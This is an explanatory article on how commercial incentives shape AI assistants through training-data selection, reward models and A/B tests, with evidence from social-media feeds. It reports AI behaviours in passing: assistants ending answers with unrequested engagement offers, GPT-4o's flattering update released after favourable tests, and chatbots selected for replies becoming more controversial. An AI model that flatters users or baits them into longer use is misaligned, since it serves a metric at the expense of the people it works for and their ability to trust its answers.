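# How commercial incentives shape AI assistants without being written into their objectives

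## Assistants, business models and indirect influence

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Companies need to earn money from the assistants they build, and that need can shape an assistant's behaviour even when nobody mentions money in its instructions or in the mathematical objective used to train it. The influence comes through decisions that staff make, such as which conversations to train on and which version to release.

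The effects are often small. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, a writer recounts asking ChatGPT what a heart valve replacement is. ChatGPT gave a complete answer with helpful images, then offered, unprompted, to explain what having the operation feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are and which famous people have had valve surgery.

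Some assistants seem to offer users further work even when no operator has told them to. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, by a researcher about to join the evaluation company Apollo Research, reports how eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered everyday requests without a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that come before the user's message. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat offered further work unasked in 19% of its answers, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 71%. Google's two models did so in under 7%. ChatGPT users had also been complaining of clickbait-like teasers at the end of answers, but none appeared in the 864 test responses. The researcher attributes the teasers to a change in ChatGPT's system prompt, because they seem to have started in several models at once and to have stopped in all of them by 17 March.

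So the plain offers are a habit the models picked up in training, whatever ChatGPT's own instructions may have added. A complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *I can't counter the "Would you like..." question*, is consistent with this. The user reports that GPT-5 kept asking closing questions after being told to stop, whereas the older GPT-4o had complied, but this is one person's experience. Neither source shows whether anyone at OpenAI wanted the habit.

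### How a company makes and releases an assistant

A company first pretrains a neural network on a very large body of text. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The resulting model can continue any text but is not yet much of an assistant. Business considerations at this stage mostly concern cost.

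In supervised fine-tuning, the network trains further on example conversations in which someone has judged the assistant's answers to be good. Contractors write some of these examples and other models generate some, and a company with a popular product can also use its own users' chats. If the company favors chats that ran long, or chats from people who came back the next day, it is choosing training data by a business metric.

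The next step is to train a reward model, which predicts which responses people will prefer. It learns from preference data, which are records of people comparing two responses to the same prompt and marking the one they like better. A company can add user signals, such as a thumbs-up or a further message. A business metric can also enter through the choice of these signals.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its responses score well. In its common form the objective is to maximise

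E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is a prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the assistant in training and π_ref the assistant as it stood before this stage. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the penalty for drifting. For tasks such as coding, an automatic check can take the place of r. There is no revenue in this formula. But people chose the prompts and people chose what r learned from, and the optimisation will pursue whatever r rewards, including things that nobody noticed in the preference data.

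The company now has several candidate versions and builds a product around each, with a system prompt and default settings. It often chooses between them with an A/B test, in which it gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. If the company ships whichever version scores highest on a business metric, that metric works as an objective, although no training step computes it. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users, was released after favourable A/B tests.

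### What the metrics measure

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by messages sent, session length or days active. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Upsell means moving a user to a paid plan or a more expensive one. The closing offer in the heart valve case could plausibly raise engagement, since some people will accept it. It may not raise retention, because an irritated user may send more messages this week and cancel next month.

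All of these can serve as a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one actually wants. A company would like to know whether its assistant was useful, but its logs do not record usefulness. They do record return visits. The trouble is that people return for more than one reason. Write the return visits that a version produces as

M = U + H

where U is the part owed to real usefulness and H the part owed to habit, flattery or hooks. A test that ranks versions by M cannot tell a gain in U from an equal gain in H. Making a model more accurate is hard work, whereas making it more agreeable is comparatively easy, so one should expect some of the gains to come from H even if every member of the team cares only about U.

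Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. It can arise without a commercial motive, since people paid to compare responses may also favour the flattering one. A commercial metric gives developers a second reason to keep it.

### Instructions, unstated goals and side effects

The plainest way to make an assistant serve a commercial interest is to instruct it explicitly. For example, an operator might write in the system prompt that the assistant should recommend a sponsor's hotels. Anyone who obtains the prompt can then see why the assistant recommends them.

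A company can also pursue a goal that it never states to the model. Suppose managers want more users to return after a month, so the team trains the model on conversations with users who did. The goal is deliberate and could appear in planning documents and on dashboards, but the model gets only examples and scores.

The behaviour may also be an unintended side effect of selection. For example, a team might treat return visits as a sign of quality and ship the version that users return to most often, which happens to end more of its answers with a question.

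Indirect influence here covers unstated goals and unintended side effects. A sponsor named in the prompt is a direct influence and is included mainly for contrast.

Real cases don't always fit these definitions neatly. If the researcher's explanation of the ChatGPT teasers is right, they came from an instruction, but its wording probably had another purpose and the teasers were a surprise. The quick fix is some evidence of an accident, though a company embarrassed by a deliberate choice might have acted just as fast. An accident can also become a policy without any change in the assistant's output, as when a team notices that closing questions raise return visits and decides to keep them. Outsiders who see only the output therefore have little evidence of whether an effect is intended.

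Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, offer a definition that avoids intentions altogether. They call commercial influence a shift in a model's outputs that serves an identifiable commercial interest, relative to what the model would have produced without the intervention. For a product x, a user's preferences u and a context c, the influence of an intervention π is

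P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

that is, the probability that the model recommends x, or the user selects it, with the intervention, minus the same probability without it. They sort interventions by who is behind them: advertisers who pay the platform, a platform that favours its own products, or third parties who manipulate the model without the platform's cooperation. A retention habit comes nearest to a platform favouring its own product.

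The formula is easy to apply to a sponsor in the prompt, because one can delete the line and run the model again. When the influence comes from selection, there is no line to delete, and the natural baseline would be a version that the company trained or chose without looking at the metric. That version may not exist, and if it does, the company has it.

Qiu and Mei also caution that commercial influence is not always harmful, because people short of time can benefit from a system that brings up a relevant product. Closing offers are not always harmful either, since some heart patients would want the survival rates.

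### How assistants earn money

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, advertising, enterprise offerings and usage-based APIs as sources of income. An API lets a customer's software call the model, usually at a price per token.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $16.96 billion. The two revenue figures are not quite comparable, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

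A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee until they cancel, so cancellations matter a great deal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (April 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets and was still struggling to keep subscribers.

Advertisers pay per thousand showings or per click, and this revenue is growing fast from a low base. OpenAI put ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion at the end of August. By early December, its finance chief put it at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike and $2 billion before the holidays (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). An annualised rate projects revenue from a recent period over twelve months, so a shopping holiday inflates it. The pre-holiday rate was about 4% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue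 of about $50 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage-based pricing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, cites the company's stock-market prospectus, which lists $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, all from metered usage and subscriptions and none from advertising. About 80% came from business customers who pay for what they consume, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. OpenAI may be moving the same way. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that business customers' share of its revenue passed half in the third quarter, but this figure comes from a single trade site.

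Companion apps offer a chat partner with a personality, often a friend or a romantic interest. They typically sell subscriptions and in-app extras, and some carry advertising. Customers pay for the relationship itself, so their attachment to the product is hard to separate from their willingness to pay. Unlike a coding assistant, which is a better product if it finishes the job sooner, a companion app loses a customer when the user no longer needs it.

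### Where the incentives conflict

Suppose a user sends n messages a month, and each costs the provider c in computing power. Let F be a flat monthly fee, a the average advertising income per message, and p the price per message under metered billing.

| Source of income | Monthly contribution of the user | Effect of one more message |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | F − cn | Costs c |
| Advertising | (a − c)n | Adds a, and is profitable if a exceeds c |
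| Usage-based API | (p − c)n | Adds p, and is profitable if p exceeds c |
| Free tier without advertising | −cn | Costs c, in the hope of an upgrade |

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that subscribers pay a flat fee of $20 and each message costs the company one cent. A subscriber who sends 300 messages contributes $17, and one who sends 3,000 loses the company $10. On an advertising tier, the heavier user would bring in ten times as much revenue as the lighter one. The company therefore has a reason to keep answers short and cap usage when it charges a flat fee, and to encourage long conversations when it sells advertising.

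Anthropic's accounts follow this logic fairly closely. According to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the notes to the prospectus show that Anthropic books the computing power of free users under sales and marketing, as a cost of winning customers. The company also reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers spend roughly nine times what they spent a year earlier. It leaves individual flat-fee subscribers out of that figure because a fixed price cannot show growth in use. Among users on its Enterprise plan, those without the coding tool Claude Code spend under $75 a month on average, and the top 5% of those with it spend about twenty times as much. These heavy users are the company's best customers when it charges by usage, but they would be its most expensive ones on a flat fee.

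The table covers a single month, but a subscriber's value also depends on how long they stay. If a share r of subscribers renews each month, the average subscription lasts 1/(1 − r) months, or ten months at 90% renewal and twenty at 95%. Suppose closing questions push the 300-message subscriber to 400 messages and lift renewal from 90% to 95%. The monthly contribution falls from $17 to $16, but the lifetime contribution rises from $170 to $320. A flat fee therefore still gives a provider reason to use hooks, but it favours those that bring people back over those that only prolong conversations. The provider's ideal customer keeps renewing but seldom uses the assistant.

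Metered pricing seems to reward padding, since customers pay for every extra token. Business customers can limit this because they can compare the bill with the work done, and Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. OpenAI has been winning business partly through steep price cuts. It is reasonable to argue from this that a company that depends on business customers has less reason to cultivate habits in consumers, and 华尔街见闻 points out that Anthropic's prospectus includes no figures for daily or monthly users. However, what a company reports to investors is weak evidence of what its product teams optimise.

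Most large providers run several of these businesses at once, often on the same or closely related models. A behavior that brings in revenue on one tier can therefore appear on another, where it earns nothing or gets in the way. The forum user who wanted GPT-5 to stop asking questions, for example, was trying to feed its output directly into something else and had no use for offers to continue the conversation.

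## Evidence from recommender systems

Social media and video companies faced the same incentives years before AI assistants existed. Their feeds are the best-documented case of a business goal shaping what software shows people, because leaked documents, experiments and lawsuits have exposed many of the decisions behind them.

### How a feed ranks items

A feed is the personalised list of posts or videos that an app such as Facebook or TikTok shows its user. The software that compiles it, a recommender system, removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates, ranks them and slots in advertisements, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes. To rank the candidates, the system estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each post. It multiplies every probability by a weight and sorts the posts by the sum:

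score(u, i) = w₁ · P(like | u, i) + w₂ · P(reply | u, i) + w₃ · P(share | u, i) + …

where u is the user and i the item. Real systems often add hundreds of further terms.

The weights a feed algorithm gives to predicted likes and replies can change which post ranks higher. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X, formerly Twitter, has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking a provocative political post and a 1% chance of replying to it. With equal weights, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.101 to the political post's 0.03. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, the political post ranks higher, with a score of 0.29 to the photo's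 0.127.

More data can make the probabilities more accurate, but someone must decide what the feed is for before a reply can be given a value, and business goals influence that decision. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes four levels of objective. At the top, the company sets goals such as revenue or daily users. Below that, teams have targets for the next six to twelve months. At the third level, teams decide whether to launch a feature by looking at clicks and similar measures in experiments that typically last a week or two. The ranking weights are the lowest level. Companies would often like the weights that maximise long-term retention, but finding them takes many large, long experiments, so in practice teams can try only a few combinations.

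### YouTube's move to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube recommended videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. It then began to favour videos that increased the time a viewer spent on the site, including time spent on videos watched afterwards. YouTube said that more watching was both a sign of happier viewers and a source of more opportunities for its partners to earn revenue.

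Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that the average YouTube view lasted 3.95 minutes, up from 2.96 in March 2011. Softpedia also reported a fall in total time spent on the site, but YouTube reported an immediate rise in total time spent watching. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later YouTube account in which clicks dropped at first but retention rose in the long run.

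Watch time is probably a better proxy than clicks, since someone who abandons a video after ten seconds presumably didn't want it. However, it counts time the viewer regrets the same as time the viewer enjoyed. YouTube seems to have accepted this, because in 2016 it changed its algorithm to "focus on satisfaction", measured partly through viewer surveys, likes and shares. Fortune (2019) later reported that YouTube also had a metric for "quality watch time".

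### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice that would improve users' well-being and reduce the time they spent on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents that show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

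A like earned a Facebook post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned thirty. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends or strangers. Staff built the first version of the scoring system in just over a month, according to an internal note that CNN obtained, but Facebook told CNN that it had done significant research and tested several versions.

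The change did what the business needed. The decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved, although time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But the algorithm gave a furious comment as many points as a friendly one, and publishers and political parties noticed. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and many users told the company in surveys that their feeds had got worse.

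Other internal results were less negative. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being. The parties also had a reason to blame an algorithm for their own tone.

How managers responded to the anger is more telling than its origin as a side effect, because they chose to leave it in place after staff had reported it and they had weighed it against engagement. In 2019 they dropped a proposal to reduce the value of emoji reactions, including the angry face, and they cut that value from five likes to one and a half only in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In spring 2020 Facebook removed part of the boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares,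 but only for political and health content and in a few countries. According to a memo by the employee who proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but unwilling to launch the change if it materially reduced MSI.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

People may engage with angry posts because they want to read them, in which case the algorithm is only serving their tastes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to separate what people engage with from what they want to read by asking them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which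 feed each came from.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Readers wanted to see the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred the chronological selection for political tweets, by 0.18. So engagement seems to be a passable guide to what people want in general but a poor one for politics.

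Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted more like them. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It had about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as Twitter's own ranking. Asking people what they want therefore has its own drawback, at least with a pool this small, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally.

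Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in autumn 2024. Their 715 American participants tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their values (rank correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated slightly negatively with their values (−0.15). Replies probably explain the gap. People tended to like and repost posts they agreed with, while Democrats in particular often replied to posts they disagreed with. Although replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, the algorithm gives them a large weight. The correlations fit this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by changing the weight.

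### Why more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that even a platform that cared only about its users, and not about profit, could misjudge what they want by relying on their behavior. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips whenever it is empty. The guest who emptied it may want more, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, but the host sees only the empty bowl.

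In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, in which case the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

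A visit then has two phases. The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse carries the user through another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives the expected length T and the expected net benefit S:

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If E[S] would be negative, the considered self foresees this and does not open the app. Taking v = 2 and W = 1 for illustration:

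| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More worthwhile | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can hardly tell the second row from the fourth, although users get twenty times as much out of the second. If the platform can change only p, engagement is highest where the net benefit reaches zero. Just past that point the user quits, so the platform's dashboard would show steady success until the user left for no apparent reason.

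In the model, more tempting content can also be more valuable to users, in which case engagement and benefit rise together at first and then diverge. Return visits are somewhat more informative than session length because users decide deliberately whether to come back, but a return visit shows only that the benefit is above zero. The model assumes that users forecast their own behaviour accurately, so it leaves out people who return from habit.

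### When the system changes the user

So far the user's tastes have stayed fixed, but a feed can also alter them. Let θₜ be a person's tastes at time t, aₜ the item shown and r the resulting engagement. A system that optimises over a long period maximises

Σₜ r(aₜ, θₜ), where θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

It can increase this sum by finding better items for a person's existing tastes, or by showing items that move the person towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. For example, someone who has come to follow one running political quarrel is easier to predict than someone with many shifting interests. The formula counts gains from either method equally. A system that ranks only for the next click may still change people, but it gets no reward for doing so. YouTube moved slightly towards the longer horizon when it decided to credit a video with the viewing that followed it.

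*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that feeds have lasting effects on tastes. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching chronological-feed users to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching algorithmic-feed users to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, apparently because they kept following the accounts the algorithm had introduced them to.

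This shows that a feed can change the choices people later make for themselves, but not that X's system gained from the change or that anyone trained it to cause the change. Testing that would require comparing a ranker that optimises for the next click with one that optimises over months, on otherwise similar users.

### Evidence that the effects are small or correct themselves

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. Cunningham and colleagues report the same pattern more widely, with ranking changes typically shifting broad measures such as well-being by less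 than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

The chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content (70% more on Facebook), probably because the normal ranking also contains terms for quality. I therefore don't think these results isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

Experiments on individuals also miss any effect on what everyone else posts. In Poland, for example, a user with a chronological feed would still have seen the parties' angrier posts. If early exposure has lasting effects, as it seems to on X, switching an algorithm off for three months will not reveal them.

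Companies also have commercial reasons to consider more than engagement when ranking content. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality terms from its feed ranking, chiefly those that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month the group saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. In both cases, a launch test of one or two weeks would probably have favoured the worse feed.

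Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual posts and trained models to predict their answers. The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers.

### Courts and regulators

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, liable for harming a young woman by designing their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million. A judge upheld the verdict in June, and both companies appealed in July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

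Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 US states. The terms include a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement ended the trial in its second week, so no jury ruled on the states' evidence.

In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scroll could put users into "autopilot mode", which is close to what p measures in the model above. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In November the Commission told TikTok to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

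Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts rest on an idea of addiction that experts reject. It also argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions as design defects to get around Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. One person's case is weak evidence about the average user, and the experiments are better evidence. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

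### What carries over to assistants

The problem of choosing weights applies most directly to AI assistants. Developers face it when they decide which user signals to train on and whether to release the version with the highest return rate. A follow-up message is as ambiguous as a reply on X, since the user may be interested or may be asking again because the first answer was wrong. The danger of short tests probably applies too, because it doesn't depend on the product being a feed.

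The effects may not be the same size in assistants. A feed can only choose among posts that other people have written, whereas an assistant writes new text for one person and can adjust its tone, flattery and closing question to the conversation. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that their party analogy becomes strained once the host can engineer chips to maximise consumption, and an assistant is closer to such a host than a feed is.

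However, a feed continues by itself, while a chat stops until the user types something. Users are therefore less likely to continue on impulse, although an offer that needs only a "yes" removes much of the effort. People also often ask an assistant for things they can check. A programmer soon finds out whether the code runs, for example, but someone who wants company or reassurance has no such test.

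Assistants are also less likely than social media feeds to promote anger. Anger spread on Facebook partly because publishers and political parties competed for a place in the feed, and a private conversation has no such competition. If engagement selects for any trait in an assistant, agreeableness seems more likely.

The legal position may also differ for AI assistants. Techdirt's objection depends on other people having written the posts, and a company whose own model wrote the text would find it harder to make that argument.

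## How training data is selected

A popular assistant produces far more conversations than its developers can train on, so they have to decide whose conversations enter the pool, which ones to discard, what to ask the people who judge the rest, and which responses the model will learn to imitate. The model then learns from a response in the same way whether someone kept it for its accuracy or because the user replied.

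### From logs to training examples

Heavy users dominate chat logs unless someone corrects for it. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, released 50 million training records with the paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Each conversation appears in the dataset once for every chatbot reply. Suppose 90 people leave after two replies and 10 people stay for a hundred. Those 10 would supply 1,000 of the 1,180 records, or 85%, even though nobody chose to favour them.

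Developers then filter the pool, typically removing personal information, unsafe material and near-duplicates, and looking for conversations that went well. Nobody can read them all, so developers rely heavily on automatic signals. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), for example, proposes choosing training data by the sentiment of software developers' messages. It also identifies long conversations as one sign of a struggling user, so a filter that favours length may select conversations that went badly.

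Missing feedback is also hard to interpret. A user who gives no thumbs-up may have disliked the response or just moved on. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that some responses are more likely than others to get any reaction. For example, a user may respond to a joke with an emoji but give no feedback on a correct tax calculation.

A user who continues a conversation may be doing so to complain. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. A filter that keeps every continued conversation would count this exchange as a success. The paper's method uses the content of the objection instead. It compares the probability the model gives each word of its answer with and without the objection in its input, and trains the model away from words that the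 objection makes less likely.

Filtering training data can also select for sales. The system in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) learns partly from sessions that ended in a purchase. But when it learns from what shoppers wrote, the data also includes unsuccessful sessions, with recommendations that people rejected.

Annotators judge some of what remains, and their choices may depend on whether they are asked which of two answers is more accurate or which is more engaging. Finally, developers often use rejection sampling, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt and only the highest-scoring ones become training data.

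### Users who left

The logs contain little from people who gave up on the product. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the resulting loop with a simple equation:

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, Rₖ is the model's average error for that group, ν is the share of users who stay when error is at that level, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

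The same arithmetic applies to matters of taste. Suppose that every month 100 people who like closing questions and 100 who dislike them start using an assistant. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second stay from one month to the next, the groups settle at 1,000 and 250 users. Four fifths of active users then like closing questions, although newcomers are evenly split. A team that trained on active users' conversations or surveyed those users would conclude that closing questions are popular. The next version might ask more closing questions and drive away more of the users who dislike them.

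Hashimoto and colleagues show in a simulation that the loop can start even when two groups are the same size and the model serves both about equally well. Chance leaves one group slightly smaller, the retrained model then fits the larger group slightly better, and after 500 rounds the smaller group has almost vanished from the data. Their remedy gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst, which protects a small group even if nobody knows who belongs to it. But no method can help a group that has disappeared from the data. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) adds that a fairness rule can make the imbalance worse if it equalises something other than what makes people stay.

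Both papers concern how well a model's decisions serve different groups, so applying their findings to an assistant's manners is an inference. A company can also correct for the bias if it has kept the early conversations of people who later left.

### Three rounds of filtering

Suppose 30% of an assistant's responses end in a question. Users continue the conversation after 60% of those responses and after 40% of the others. The developers keep only the conversations that continued, train the next version to imitate the responses in them, release it and repeat.

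Of every 100 responses, 18 end in a question and get a reply (60% of 30), and 28 do not end in a question but get a reply anyway (40% of 70). Questions therefore make up 18 of the 46 responses in the training set, or 39%. Each round multiplies the odds of a question by 0.60/0.40, so they grow by half every time:

| Version | Odds of a closing question | Share of responses | Conversations that continue |
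|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 30% | 46% |
| After one round | 0.64 | 39% | 48% |
| After two rounds | 0.96 | 49% | 50% |
| After three rounds | 1.45 | 59% | 52% |

After ten rounds the share would be 96%. Every round uses the ordinary imitation loss, the sum of −log p(response | conversation) over the kept examples, which has no term for engagement.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a user picks a favourite from several outputs, as people do with image generators, and the next model trains only on the favourites. When the user has many outputs to choose from, each round multiplies the probability of an output x by e^r(x), where r(x) is how much the user likes it, and rescales the total to one. After t rounds, the model is the same as if the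 developers had used reinforcement learning to maximise r with a drift penalty of β = 1/t. In the example above, r is the logarithm of the chance that the user continues, so three rounds of filtering produce the same model as explicitly rewarding that logarithm with β = 1/3.

The example leaves out factors that would weaken the effect. Users may tire of the questions, which would lower the 60%. The questions may also not be the reason conversations continue. If the assistant asks them mainly in chatty conversations that would have continued anyway, filtering will bring more chatty conversations into the data without making the model ask more often in any given conversation.

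Developers also rarely train on filtered conversations alone. If half of each round's data came from a fixed set in which 30% of responses end in a question, the model's share would settle at 40%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this kind of mixing limits how far the model drifts, although the average reward still rises above its starting point.

People's preferences may shift as they get used to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when users' tastes move a little towards the model's typical output in every round. With filtered data alone, a kind of output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' tastes eventually crowds out everything else. With enough fixed data added, the system reaches the same end point wherever it starts. The experiments used small image generators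 and GPT-2, a text model from 2019, so they provide little evidence of how fast any of this would happen in a commercial assistant.

### Early chatbot experiments

In 2023, Chai tested selecting chatbot responses to keep real users talking. Irvine and colleagues said openly that they considered engagement the critical property of a social chatbot. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on novels and trained a smaller model to predict whether a user would continue after a given response. In most of the tests, the chatbot wrote four candidate responses at each turn, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Conversations were up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot without selection.

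In a 30-day test on new users, the team compared three things the scoring model could predict:

| Prediction used to select responses | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continuation increased conversation length the most and retention the least. The retention figures have errors of about 4.5 points, so the second and third rows may not differ, and the paper still has placeholders for some other numbers. But the first row suggests that longer conversations are a poor guide to retention. Chai applied the selection when the chatbot replied and did not change the chatbot's weights. The team planned to use the results in training later.

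Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, studied how such selection changes a chatbot's responses. They used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a public chatbot run by Meta, and chose the best of 20 candidate responses by various signals. When the signal was whether the user replied, the share of responses that asked for information rose from 32.5% to 47.5%, controversial responses from 17% to 24.5%, and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human judges liked the results no better than the original chatbot's.

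The rise in questions is less impressive than it looks, because choosing the candidate to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability also raised the share, to 43%. But that method slightly reduced controversial and unfriendly responses, so the signal probably explains why they increased when it was used. Selecting for joyful replies of at least five words halved the controversial responses to 8.5%, and judges preferred the results.

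### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

The most detailed account of this kind of training at a large company is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, March 2026). It describes how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper shows how such training works, but it isn't evidence of a hidden intention, because engagement was Meta's stated goal.

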